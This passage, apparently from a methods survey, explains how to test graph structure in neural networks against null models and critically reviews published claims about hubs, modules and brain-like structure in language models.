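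Comparison with a random network also cannot show which of several explanations is right when they all fit. The paper gives the example of a tiny network in which two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Both would easily beat a randomized network. Only an intervention can distinguish them. For example, setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. The same intervention on B refutes the explanation based on A alone.

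## Running the test and reporting it

A test against a null model has six steps. The order matters because a researcher who picks the statistic or the null after seeing the results can usually find a combination that looks significant.

1. State the claim and choose one number, the test statistic, that should be unusually high or low if the claim is true.
2. Fix the graph construction: the nodes, the edges, the treatment of negative values and the threshold rule.
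3. Choose nulls that keep whatever could produce the result without the proposed mechanism.
4. Put every null through the same analysis as the real data, including the threshold and any search for communities.
5. Compare the real value with the null values.
6. Report the size of the difference, its uncertainty and every test, including those that failed.

A common shortcut at step 4 is to find the best division of the real graph into modules and compare its modularity with the modularity of random divisions of the same graph. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, warn that this is likely to give a false positive. In any graph, the best division scores at least zero, while a random division scores below zero on average. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, give the example of a uniform random graph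 with 200 nodes and a density of 2%. This graph has no communities, but it typically has some division into seven modules with a modularity of about 0.49. That division has about 36 edges inside each module, compared with about eight for a random division.

### The p-value and its resolution

Suppose a researcher generates m nulls, and b of them have a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

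p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The added ones count the real graph. If the null hypothesis is true, the real graph is one more draw from the null model, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The chance that at most b nulls match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the equivalent point that the plain proportion is already correct if the original data are included among the randomized versions.

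Unless one is added to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value, a real graph that is more extreme than every null graph gets p = 0. A true p-value can't be zero, since the null model could always have produced the real graph. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

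The number of nulls limits how small the p-value can be. If the real graph beats all 50 nulls, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, however far the graph is from them. With 1,000 nulls, the minimum is about 0.001. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is valid for any number of nulls, and that 20 are enough to get below 0.05. But with few nulls, a borderline p-value can vary a lot from one random set of nulls to another. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate from 100 nulls will typically fall between 0.04 and 0.08, and the estimate from 1,000 nulls between 0.044 and 0.058.

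The formula also assumes that the program samples the null model correctly. Edge swapping does this only after enough swaps for the chain to mix. In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) ran a standard swapping program four times on one bacterial gene network, with 10,000 null graphs per run. The estimated p-value for the same pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. Generating the null graphs again with a different random seed is an easy way to catch this problem.

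### Why a z-score needs an effect size

Many studies report a z-score instead, which is the real value minus the mean of the null values, divided by their standard deviation. Converting a z-score to a p-value assumes that the null values follow a bell curve, but those of graph measures often do not. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) gives maximum modularity as an example. Fodor and colleagues cite a published motif with a z-score of 2011.9, which would imply a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹. They calculate that no pattern in that network could have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸.

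A z-score is undefined when every null value is the same. *Graph animals, subgraph sampling and motif search in large networks* found seven-node patterns in a yeast protein network that appeared in none of the rewired graphs. The null counts were all zero, so their standard deviation was also zero, and the study could give only lower bounds for those z-scores. The p-value can still be computed, and with m rewired graphs it is 1/(1 + m).

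A very narrow null distribution makes tiny differences look important. In the fly larva that Therianos simulated, the amplification ratios of the rewired graphs had a standard deviation of 0.007. Of 1,000 rewired graphs, 21 had a higher ratio than the real wiring, so p = 0.022, but the real wiring's ratio was only 1.2% above their average. Therianos reports effect sizes for this reason.

Z-scores also tend to grow with network size. If a null averages 100 triangles with a standard deviation of 10, a 20% excess gives z = 2. In a larger network where the null averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the same 20% excess gives z = 20. *Analysis of Triplet Motifs in Biological Signed Oriented Graphs* (2018) therefore divides each pattern's z-score by the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores to compare the relative importance of patterns across networks.

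Shares of an effect can also mislead when the effect is measured in z-scores. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, weight placement accounted for similar shares of the apparent effect under two nulls, 79% and 77%, but its contribution in units of prediction error was 0.067 under one null and 0.017 under the other.

The simplest effect size is the difference between the real value and the null average, in the measure's own units. A ratio is also useful but doesn't show the scale. *On alternative formulations of the small-world metric in complex networks* (2015) compares two networks, one with a clustering of 0.05 where 0.025 is expected, and one with a clustering of 1 where 0.5 is expected. Both ratios are 2, but the results can differ greatly in statistical significance. A report should therefore give the real value, the null average, the spread of the null values and the p-value.

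### Four sources of variation

| What varies | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Null draws | Generate more nulls | How precise the p-value is for this graph |
| Input texts | Resample whole texts and rebuild the graph | Whether other texts would give a similar result |
| Community-detection runs | Repeat the search from different random starts | Whether the groups are stable |
| Training seeds | Analyse several models trained in the same way | Whether the result holds beyond one model |

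The right unit to resample is the text rather than the token, because tokens from the same text share their context. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the equivalent mistake in network engineering, which is to simulate a million data packets in one run and treat them as a million experiments. The run is "one experimental unit, observed a million times". This error is usually called pseudoreplication.

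Community detection adds randomness of its own. *Community detection in network neuroscience* shows two divisions of one network that both have a modularity of 0.54 but assign some nodes to different groups. According to *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009), a network typically has an enormous number of such near-optimal divisions, which can differ even in which nodes they place in the largest module. The maximum modularity is much more stable. McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting 1% of a graph's edges changes it by less than 0.02, although deleting a single edge can change which division is best. A few searches can therefore be enough to support a claim about the modularity score. Claims about particular modules need many searches, which consensus clustering can combine by counting how often each pair of nodes lands in the same group and then clustering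 those counts.

Rewiring one model's graph a thousand times shows how that graph compares with randomized versions of itself. It gives no evidence about other models, because all the rewirings start from the same trained weights. Another training run, with different initial weights and a different order of examples, might have produced a graph with no unusual structure.

Suppose a researcher trains five models, and their clustering exceeds the null average by 0.12, 0.03, 0.09, −0.01 and 0.07. The first model might well be more clustered than all 1,000 of its rewirings. But the average excess is 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.003 to 0.123, so the five models do not quite establish that this kind of training produces extra clustering. Generating more rewirings would not narrow the interval much, because its width depends on the differences between the five models.

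Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT so that researchers could make claims about a training procedure instead of a single model. Their method for estimating uncertainty resamples the models and the test examples separately. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same principle by treating each training seed as one observation, even though it tests each model on 200 questions. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds. Most language models are available in only one seed, though *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 models as options. A study of one model can still be useful if it limits its claim to that model.

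### Correcting for many tests

Graph studies easily produce hundreds of tests. Testing three measures at five thresholds in each of 12 layers requires 180 tests. Even if no layer has unusual structure, a 5% cut-off will give about nine significant results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/180, or about 0.00028. With 1,000 nulls, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no result could pass. Reaching 0.00028 takes at least 3,599 nulls. Holm's method needs at least as many for any result to pass, because it also compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/180. It is slightly more lenient after that, comparing the next smallest with 0.05/179 and so on, and stopping at the first failure.

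Bonferroni is often too strict for graphs because the tests overlap. Graphs at different thresholds share edges, and Fodor and colleagues found two patterns whose counts had a correlation of −0.999 across null graphs. A correction based on the largest statistic, due to Westfall and Young, takes this overlap into account:

1. For each null, compute all 180 measures.
2. Convert each one to a z-score, using the average and standard deviation of that measure across the nulls.
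3. Keep only the largest of the 180 z-scores for each null.
4. Compare each real z-score with this list of maxima, using the usual p-value formula.

Suppose the best real result has a z-score of 3.4 and beats all 999 nulls on its own measure, so its uncorrected p-value is 0.001. If 37 of the nulls have a z-score of at least 3.4 somewhere among their 180 results, the corrected p-value is (37 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.038. Bonferroni would give 180 × 0.001 = 0.18. The z-scores only put the measures on a common scale, so the method does not assume they are normally distributed. Each null must go through all 180 analyses, because using separate nulls for each measure would lose the correlations between results.

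Therianos used this correction across 105 combinations of brain circuit and measure. The concentration of driving modes in the mushroom body remained significant, with corrected p-values of 0.002 and 0.003.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides 290 tests into seven families and applies Holm's method within each. The strictest cut-off in a family of 15 is 0.0033, compared with 0.00017 for all 290 together. This is reasonable if the families answer different questions, but a researcher who draws the boundaries after seeing the results could choose them so that more results pass.

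### A complete test on twelve neurons

In an invented example, a researcher records 12 neurons in one layer of a language model over 200 texts of 60 tokens each, and claims that the neurons form clusters because they respond to related content. The graph connects the ten pairs of neurons with the strongest positive correlations, 15% of the 66 pairs. The test statistic is the graph's average clustering coefficient. The researcher decides in advance to use three null models, with 999 draws from each.

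The graph has three separate triangles, made up of neurons 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Their nine edges have correlations of about 0.4. The tenth edge joins neurons 10 and 11, with a correlation of 0.02, and neuron 12 has no edges. The nine neurons in triangles each have a clustering coefficient of 1 and the other three have 0, so the average is 0.75.

| Null | Average clustering | Excess in the real graph | Nulls at 0.75 or above | p |
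|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random graph | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0 of 999 | 0.001 |
| Degree-preserving | 0.04 | 0.71 | 1 of 999 | 0.002 |
| Surrogate activations, with texts swapped | 0.70 | 0.05 | 104 of 999 | 0.105 |

The uniform null shows that density does not explain the clustering. Ten edges placed at random among 12 nodes rarely form more than one triangle.

The degree-preserving null shows that the neurons' degrees do not explain the three triangles either. Nine neurons have two edges, two have one and one has none. The graph is small enough to count every graph with these degrees. There are 635,347, and only 280 have three triangles, so the exact probability is 0.0004. The null triangle counts are far from a bell curve, because 87% of the null graphs have no triangles. If they followed one, the z-score of 7.6 would mean a much smaller probability, about one in 100 trillion.

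Swapping whole texts separately for each neuron removes any correlation due to shared content, but the three triangles reappear in every surrogate because the neurons in each triangle are active at similar token positions. Neurons 1 to 3 are most active in the first third of every text, neurons 4 to 6 in the middle and neurons 7 to 9 at the end. Only the tenth edge moves. In about one surrogate in ten it again falls among neurons 10, 11 and 12, and clustering stays at 0.75. In the rest it connects one of those neurons to a triangle, and clustering drops to 0.69.

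The claim about content therefore fails. The clusters exist, but shared preferences for token position account for them, while density and degree do not. A surrogate that shuffled each neuron's tokens separately would have destroyed those preferences too, so its average clustering would have been about 0.07 and the claim would have passed. The researcher could next subtract each neuron's average activity at each position and repeat the test. The researcher would need untrained copies of the network to find out whether training created the position preferences.

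A p-value of 0.105 does not by itself show that position explains all the clustering, because a weak test can miss a real effect. The averages are more informative here, since the surrogates reproduce 0.70 of the 0.75. To claim that nothing remains, the researcher should decide beforehand how small an excess is negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval for the excess lies within that margin, as Krishnamachari advises for claims of equivalence.

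Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, found a similar reversal in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov looked for loops in how the model arranges genes. In lung tissue, 11 of 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than a null that shuffled the features of each gene's representation. None of 24 tests was significant against a null that rewired the nearest-neighbour graph while preserving each node's degree. This second result is hard to interpret because triangles fill in loops in this method and rewiring breaks up triangles, so the rewired graphs may have unusually many loops.

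### What to report

Krishnamachari recommends giving the absolute effect first, then the relative effect, the confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the significance test. For the invented example, the main result might be written: "Average clustering was 0.75, compared with 0.70 in 999 surrogates that kept each neuron's response to token position (excess 0.05, p = 0.105; one layer of one model, density 15%)." The results for the other two nulls should follow, along with what each null keeps.

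A report should also describe how well the nulls worked. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) does this well, reporting that it used 20 rewired graphs with five successful swaps per edge, and that about 98.7% of proposed swaps succeeded. It also reports the side effects of the rewiring, which left far fewer pairs of neurons connected in both directions and shortened the paths from the sensory neurons to the outputs. Either change might explain a difference in performance.

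Failed tests belong in the report too. Kendiukhov used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about the gene model and published all the results. About 40 were at least partly positive, roughly 27 passed their main null, and fewer than 15 passed when compared against whichever null set the highest bar. At least 15 hypotheses had large raw effects that disappeared under strict nulls. If the study had reported only the roughly 27 that passed their main null, readers would not have known how many hypotheses were tested.

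### The least set of nulls for each claim

These are minimum requirements. For any graph made from correlations, the surrogates should keep token position and slow variation within each text.

| Claim | Least set of nulls | A comparison that cannot support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has hubs | Weight graph: weights shuffled within each layer. Correlation graph: surrogate activations, plus random correlation matrices | A degree-preserving null, which contains the same hubs |
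| The network has modules | Weight graph: degrees, strengths and layers kept, with the same community search on every null. Correlation graph: surrogates and random correlation matrices, with the same search | Random divisions of the real graph |
| The network is a small world | Random and lattice graphs with the same degrees. Correlation graph: also surrogates and random correlation matrices | The uniform random graph alone |
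| A motif is unusually common | Swaps that keep each node's incoming and outgoing edges, the layers and, for attention, the distance between tokens | The uniform random graph |
| The degrees are heavy-tailed | A null that randomizes the values before the threshold, such as a thresholded bell curve for independent connection values or random correlation matrices for a correlation graph | Any null that randomizes the finished graph |
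| Training created the structure | Several untrained copies, plus the nulls listed for that kind of structure, and several training seeds if the claim goes beyond one model | Rewirings of the trained graph alone |

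## Published claims about graph structure in language models

Zheng and colleagues, who found the recurring hubs in Qwen2.5, also claim that their correlation graphs predict how well a model handles a text and differ between true and false statements. They compared the graphs with ordinary activations and the hubs with other units, but they did not use untrained copies of the model, surrogate activations or texts of equal length as controls, so several ordinary explanations remain possible.

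Their "neurons" are the coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. Random rotations of the hidden state would therefore be another useful null model for the hubs.

### Predicting perplexity from a graph

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Zheng and colleagues took about 10,000 web texts per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long, and built one graph per text. They trained probes on 80% of the texts to predict perplexity and tested them on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained.

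| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, small neural network | Graph, linear probe | Graph, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The paper concludes that topology contains much richer information than activation. But the graph probe received far more data per text than the activation probe. In GPT-2, the activation probe received 768 numbers, while the graph probe received a 768 × 768 table of correlations, or 589,824 numbers. The linear graph probe therefore had 71 times as many weights as training texts. It still worked on texts outside the training set, so memorization doesn't explain its score. However, the correlations are a summary of the activations, and a far more detailed one than a single value per neuron. A fairer test would reduce the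 graph to each neuron's strength, so that both probes get 768 numbers, or give the activation probe a similarly detailed summary that ignores which neurons vary together.

Two of their results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. When they kept only 1% of the edges, about 2,900 in GPT-2, R² stayed above 0.6. They also designed a smaller probe, a graph neural network whose number of weights grows with n instead of n², and R² reached 0.91 on the sparse graphs of larger models. However, even a graph with 2,900 weighted edges contains more numbers than the activation probe received, so the comparison is still uneven.

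Text length is a simpler concern. The average squared correlation between unrelated neurons is roughly 1/T for T independent tokens, which is 0.0039 for 256 tokens and 0.0010 for 1,024. With hundreds of thousands of pairs to average over, a probe could use this difference to estimate text length quite precisely. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for the later tokens. Cutting every text to 256 tokens would remove the difference in length, and a probe given only the length would measure how well length alone predicts perplexity.

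The graphs may also reflect the wording of the text more than the organization of the model. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and it also makes the hidden states repeat. Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that the text matters. They trained a system to recognize which graphs from two different models came from the same text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 to 0.92 for models from different families, which have no neurons in common. Much of a graph's content must therefore come from the text, although text length could also have helped the system match graphs. This result also weakens their proposal to use the graphs as fingerprints of a model. Versions of Pythia-160M with up to 16,000 steps of further training still scored above 0.96, but that is not far above the score for unrelated models.

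A researcher could separate these explanations by running the same texts through an untrained copy of the model, building graphs from it, and using them to predict the trained model's perplexity. The copy has learned nothing about language, so any success would have to come from length, repetition and word frequencies. If R² stayed near 0.85, the original result would be little evidence of what training had done to the network. If it fell to 0.4, the trained model's correlations would contain something beyond those properties of the text.

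### What silencing the hubs shows

A network uses the same weights for every text, so its hubs should be somewhat stable across texts. The average graphs for ten academic subjects all had correlations above 0.9 with one another. Zheng and colleagues interpret this stability as a "default network", by analogy with the brain. But drift with token position or a spike at the first token would also make the same neurons hubs in every text. Surrogates that swap whole texts separately for each neuron preserve both effects. If the same 40 neurons were still hubs in the surrogates, their hub status would not depend on what the texts were about.

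The ablation experiment is stronger evidence that the hubs matter. The team set the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero at every token, which is about nine neurons in the smallest model and 51 in the largest, and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the neurons with the highest activation reduced it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs reduced accuracy more than either of these in every model.

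MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. If the losses are relative to each model's original accuracy, they are about as large as they would be if every model were guessing.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy lost after silencing hubs | Starting accuracy that would give this loss if the model fell to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3B | 61.6% | 65% |
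| 7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| 14B | 69.8% | 83% |

The starting accuracies are plausible for models of these sizes. The larger drops in accuracy in larger models are poor evidence that those models depend more on their hubs, because they start with higher accuracy and so have more to lose.

The experiment shows that the model depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on them because of their position in the graph. Zeroing a coordinate of the hidden state can break a model for reasons that don't involve correlations. A neuron may have a large, nearly constant value that later layers rely on. Later layers also rescale the hidden state to a standard size, so if one coordinate supplies 90% of its squared length, removing it makes all the others about three times larger after rescaling.

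The comparison with high-activation neurons partly addresses this and is the best evidence that degree adds something. However, ranking neurons by average activation could miss those with large negative values or those that spike at a single token. Such spikes also produce high correlations, so degree might just be a better way of finding neurons that spike.

A matched ablation would go further:

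1. For each hub, find other neurons in the same layer with a similar average, variance, largest value and total outgoing weight.
2. Draw many sets of these matched neurons, each as large as the set of hubs.
3. Replace each silenced neuron's activity with its average at that token position, instead of zero.
4. Compare the damage from silencing the hubs with the range of damage from the matched sets.

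The hubs may have no good matches, for example if they are the only neurons with extreme values. The effects of degree and extreme values would then be impossible to separate in that model. Even if ablating the hubs did clearly more damage than ablating their matches, this would show that degree predicts importance, but the model might still not be using the correlations themselves. An edge in a correlation graph is not a part of the model, and nobody can cut it without changing the activity of at least one of the two neurons.

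That could still be useful for pruning. When Zheng and colleagues silenced the 25% of neurons with the lowest degree in one layer of the 1.5B model, the model's MMLU accuracy stayed above 51%, compared with 30% for WANDA, an established pruning method. Because silencing a random 1% of neurons had so little effect, this result also needs a comparison with silencing a random 25%.

Another published claim concerns a "STEM neuron" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Changing its activity altered answers to science and mathematics questions 3.57 times as much as answers to social science questions. The neuron came from a sweep through individual neurons, and the most extreme of 896 neurons will look specialized even if none is. The right null distribution comes from shuffling the subject labels among the questions, repeating the whole sweep, and recording the largest ratio each time.

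### Detecting false answers

Zheng and colleagues tested hallucination detection on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with several true and false answers each. They joined each question to each of its answers, giving 5,918 texts, and trained a probe on the correlation graph to tell true from false. The probe was up to 9.73% more accurate than probes of ordinary activations and three published detection methods.

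The models read these answers but did not write them, so the test measures how well the graphs distinguish false statements in the input, which may differ from the errors a model makes itself. Each question has about seven answers. If the team split the answers to one question between the training and test sets, the probe could recognize a reworded version of an answer it had already seen. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same set would prevent this.

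Length matters more here than for perplexity because the texts are short, and chance correlations are larger in short texts. If true answers tend to be longer or more carefully qualified than false ones, a probe could learn those differences from the graph. A classifier given only the words and the word count would show how much of the probe's accuracy those differences could explain.

The team also measured whether graphs of true answers resemble one another more than they resemble graphs of false answers to the same question. They calculated

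C = C_TT + C_HH − 2C_TH,

where C_TT is the average correlation between the graphs of two true answers, C_HH is the same for two false answers, and C_TH is for one of each. The index was positive for more than 80% of the questions. Shuffling the true and false labels within each question would show what share to expect by chance. That null would not be enough, however, because several true answers to a question often say the same thing in different words, and similar wording can produce similar graphs. An untrained copy would have the same advantage, so a higher index in the trained model would be better evidence that the graphs reflect truth.

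The detector may still work well on new questions, but only a test with scrambled edges could credit that to the graph.

### Randomizing the brain instead of the model

*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely the graphs of 62,480 attention heads, from 151 language, vision and multimodal models, resemble human brain networks. It uses strong graph nulls, but only for the brain networks.

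To get a graph that doesn't depend on any particular input, they passed only position vectors through each head. These vectors tell a model where each token stands. If P contains the position vectors, W_Q and W_K are the head's learned query and key weights, and d is the head's width, the graph is

A = softmax(P W_Q (P W_K)ᵀ / √d),

with an extra term for models that encode relative positions. The nodes are 50 positions for language models and 197 for vision models. The team averaged the two directions of each edge and then summarized the graph with five numbers: clustering, modularity, the spread of node strengths, path length and global efficiency. They calculated the same five numbers for seven brain networks, using scans of 1,042 people, and measured the cosine similarity between the profiles.

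To build its null models, the study kept the strongest 50% of the positive connections in each brain network and randomized them in three ways, with 1,000 graphs each. One null preserved density and edge weights, another approximately preserved degrees, and the third preserved degrees exactly. In every category of model, the heads resembled the real brain networks significantly more than the randomized ones.

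This shows that the resemblance depends on how the brain's connections are arranged. But the brain networks are correlation graphs, and rewiring removes much of their clustering, so any graph with high clustering might resemble the original more than it resembles the rewired version. Attention graphs of this kind easily have high clustering, because a softmax gives every pair of positions some weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that social and transport networks share such properties with brains, and do not claim that similar graph measures imply similar computation.

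Other comparisons would test the models' side of the claim.

| What to randomize or replace | What a greater resemblance in the real comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The brain's connections, as in the study | The arrangement of the brain's connections matters |
| The model graph's connections, keeping node strengths and token distances | The head's arrangement matters beyond strong nodes and local attention |
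| The model's weights, using untrained copies | Training makes heads more brain-like |
| The brain, using another clustered network | The resemblance is specific to brains |

As one further control on the models' side, the study expresses each of the five measures as a z-score against random graphs with the same number of nodes, density and edge weights as the head's graph. This addresses the difference between 50 and 197 positions. However, the random graphs do not preserve the degrees or the distances between tokens, and the head's graph still comes from trained model weights.

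Untrained copies are especially important for recent language models. Llama, Qwen and many others encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so they have no position vectors to put into the formula. Chen and colleagues instead borrowed vectors from GPT-2 or a vision model and stretched them to fit. To check this on two Qwen models, they replaced the borrowed vectors with shuffled ones, random noise and a mathematical wave pattern, and also tried real attention averaged over many inputs. The resemblance to the brain barely changed, and they concluded that the learned weights are mainly responsible for it.

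The check varied the position vectors but not the weights. If random noise can replace the positions without much effect, random numbers might be able to replace the weights too, in which case the procedure itself would produce the resemblance. Testing this would take little compute, since the formula requires only the weight matrices.

The five measures also give profiles few ways to differ. Clustering, path length and efficiency were strongly correlated across the heads, and two dimensions explained 96% of the variation in the heads' similarities to the seven brain networks. Two random directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9 about 0.7% of the time in five dimensions, but about 14% of the time in two. A high similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the five measures were independent.

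Differences between trained models are more reliable, because every model went through much the same procedure. For example, the vision model DINOv2 resembled the brain networks less than either its predecessor DINO or its successor DINOv3. Among the DeiT vision models, which were trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, the larger ones had a smaller share of brain-like heads. The causes are uncertain, because the models differ in many ways.

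The team found no significant relation between brain resemblance and ImageNet accuracy across 30 models (r = 0.27, p = 0.16) and rightly calls this inconclusive. Each model's score is a sum over all its heads, so it partly reflects the number of heads. An average over heads would be easier to interpret.

### Modules among attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads as nodes. While a model wrote a 100-token response, they recorded the size of each head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the current outputs give about the next ones, and split this information into parts. Redundancy is information that either head provides alone, and synergy is information that only the two together provide. They built one graph with redundancy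 as the edge weights and another with synergy. In a mixture-of-experts model, they used the experts as nodes instead. In every model, the redundancy graph had higher modularity and the synergy graph had higher global efficiency, as in the human brain.

The definitions may account for some of this. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with a formula for redundancy that makes the problem easy to see. For heads i and j, it is

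R_ij = min{I(i; i′), I(i; j′), I(j; i′), I(j; j′)},

where I is mutual information and a prime marks the output at the next token. Two heads can have high redundancy only if each predicts the other, so redundancy is a form of similarity. Similarity tends to be transitive, and a graph built from it will usually contain tight groups. Heads in the same layer also read the same input, so the modules might simply be layers. A suitable null would keep each head's drift over the response and the total weight between each pair of layers.

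If the distance between two heads is one divided by the weight of their edge, doubling every weight doubles the efficiency but changes neither the arrangement of the weights nor the modularity. The average weight may differ between the synergy and redundancy graphs, so each graph's efficiency should be compared with that of copies in which the weights have been shuffled.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did track how the distribution of synergy and redundancy across layers changes during training. In fully trained models, synergy is greatest in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. This pattern is absent at the earliest checkpoints of Pythia-1B and develops gradually. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this as evidence that the pattern is learned.

 

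The pattern also appears in attention heads and experts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* takes this as a sign that the pattern is a general property of trained transformers. But the published comparison across training covers only the layers, not modularity or efficiency. Calculating those two measures at the same early checkpoints would show whether training also produces them.

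Zhang and colleagues found similar graph differences in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, though less clearly in Gemma. They decline to use these results as primary evidence because the results depend on how the graphs are built and drawn. This caution is sensible because the same procedure produced the graphs for all five models, so agreement among them cannot rule out bias from that procedure.

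Both teams also compared the heads they identified with random heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. They also fine-tuned only half the heads of a small Qwen model. Training the most synergistic half worked better than training a random half with reinforcement learning, by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs each, but the choice made no significant difference with supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the most synergistic heads first generally hurt accuracy more than removing heads at random.

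These results are better evidence than the graph measures that the heads matter, but they do not show that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from nearly the whole model. Damaging the middle layers might do more harm whichever heads are affected. Drawing the random heads from the same layers would control for this.

### Communities that come from the labels

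In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025), the nodes are the weight matrices of Llama 2 models, seven in each layer, and the edges represent shared skills. The team built the graph in four steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills each question requires, for up to 100 questions from each of 174 datasets.
2. They pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each weight matrix survived, adjusted for the change in accuracy.
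3. They combined the two tables to score how important each matrix is for each skill.
4. They joined two matrices more strongly the more their skill scores overlapped.

A standard algorithm then divided this graph into communities. Step 4 creates triangles because it connects every pair of matrices that matter for the same skill. Rewiring the finished graph would remove these triangles, so almost any graph of this kind would look modular by comparison. A better null shuffles the skill labels among the datasets and then repeats steps 3 and 4. It should also account for matrix type, because one of the two pruning methods removed clearly different shares of the weights from attention and feedforward matrices, and some communities might only reflect that difference.

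Bhandari and colleagues report that the communities have significantly different mixes of skills. This result is partly circular, since the graph connects matrices that share skills.

The communities failed two other tests that were harder to pass. Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills into communities and compared these with standard categories such as memory and language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were between −0.05 and 0.08. The researchers also fine-tuned only the matrices in the community relevant to a set of skills. The weights changed more than in random sets of the same size, but accuracy was not clearly better, and fine-tuning every matrix worked best. They conclude that skills in these models are widely distributed. This negative result is more convincing than the communities themselves because it was checked against random sets.

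### Heavy tails above a cut-off

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) describes a language model designed as a network of interacting neurons. The paper reports that the model performs about as well as GPT-2-style models of the same size, and that its neuron graph has high modularity and a heavy-tailed degree distribution, meaning a few neurons have far more connections than most.

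The model's connection strengths come from multiplying narrow matrices, which can make degrees uneven even without training. Suppose each neuron has a list of 256 random numbers, and the strength of a connection is the dot product of two neurons' lists. A neuron with larger numbers overall will have stronger connections to all the others. If an edge requires a strength of three standard deviations, a neuron whose list has a Euclidean length one standard deviation above average will have about 2.4 times as many edges as one whose list is one standard deviation below. Neurons with similar lists will also connect to similar partners, which can create communities.

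If training produces the heavy tail, the tail should be heavier than the one calculated in the same way, with the same cut-off, from untrained matrices or from trained matrices with shuffled entries. A degree-preserving null model could test only the modularity, and it would not show how much of the modularity comes from the narrow matrices.

The vocabulary graphs in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* also have heavy-tailed degree distributions in all six models, at a cut-off chosen separately for each model. These distributions cover only tokens with at least one edge. The study also uses average degree, modularity and a measure of communities as a fingerprint of each model. Average degree depends directly on the cut-off, so a useful check would be whether the fingerprints still differ when all the graphs have the same density.

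### Structure that survives

Some graph structure differs by a wide margin from what a degree-preserving null model produces. *Structure Before Sampling* (2026) gives an example from outside neural networks, a graph of recorded utterances used to choose training data for speech synthesis.

| Language | Modularity | Modularity with the same degrees | Path length | Random path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
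| Bangla | 0.470 | 0.172 | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| English | 0.404 | 0.177 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Clustering was also at least eight times the null value in Bangla and four times in English, at every degree. Uneven degrees do not explain these results. With only five null graphs of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, but the size of the differences is more informative here. But if the edges join similar utterances, similarity alone could produce many of the triangles, as it does in correlation graphs.

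The best-supported findings inside language models are changes over training. Synergy develops in the middle layers of Pythia-1B, and a link between boundary units and amplification, absent at step 0, emerges in OLMo. The evidence for each change comes from a single training run.

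## Baselines for circuits and attribution graphs

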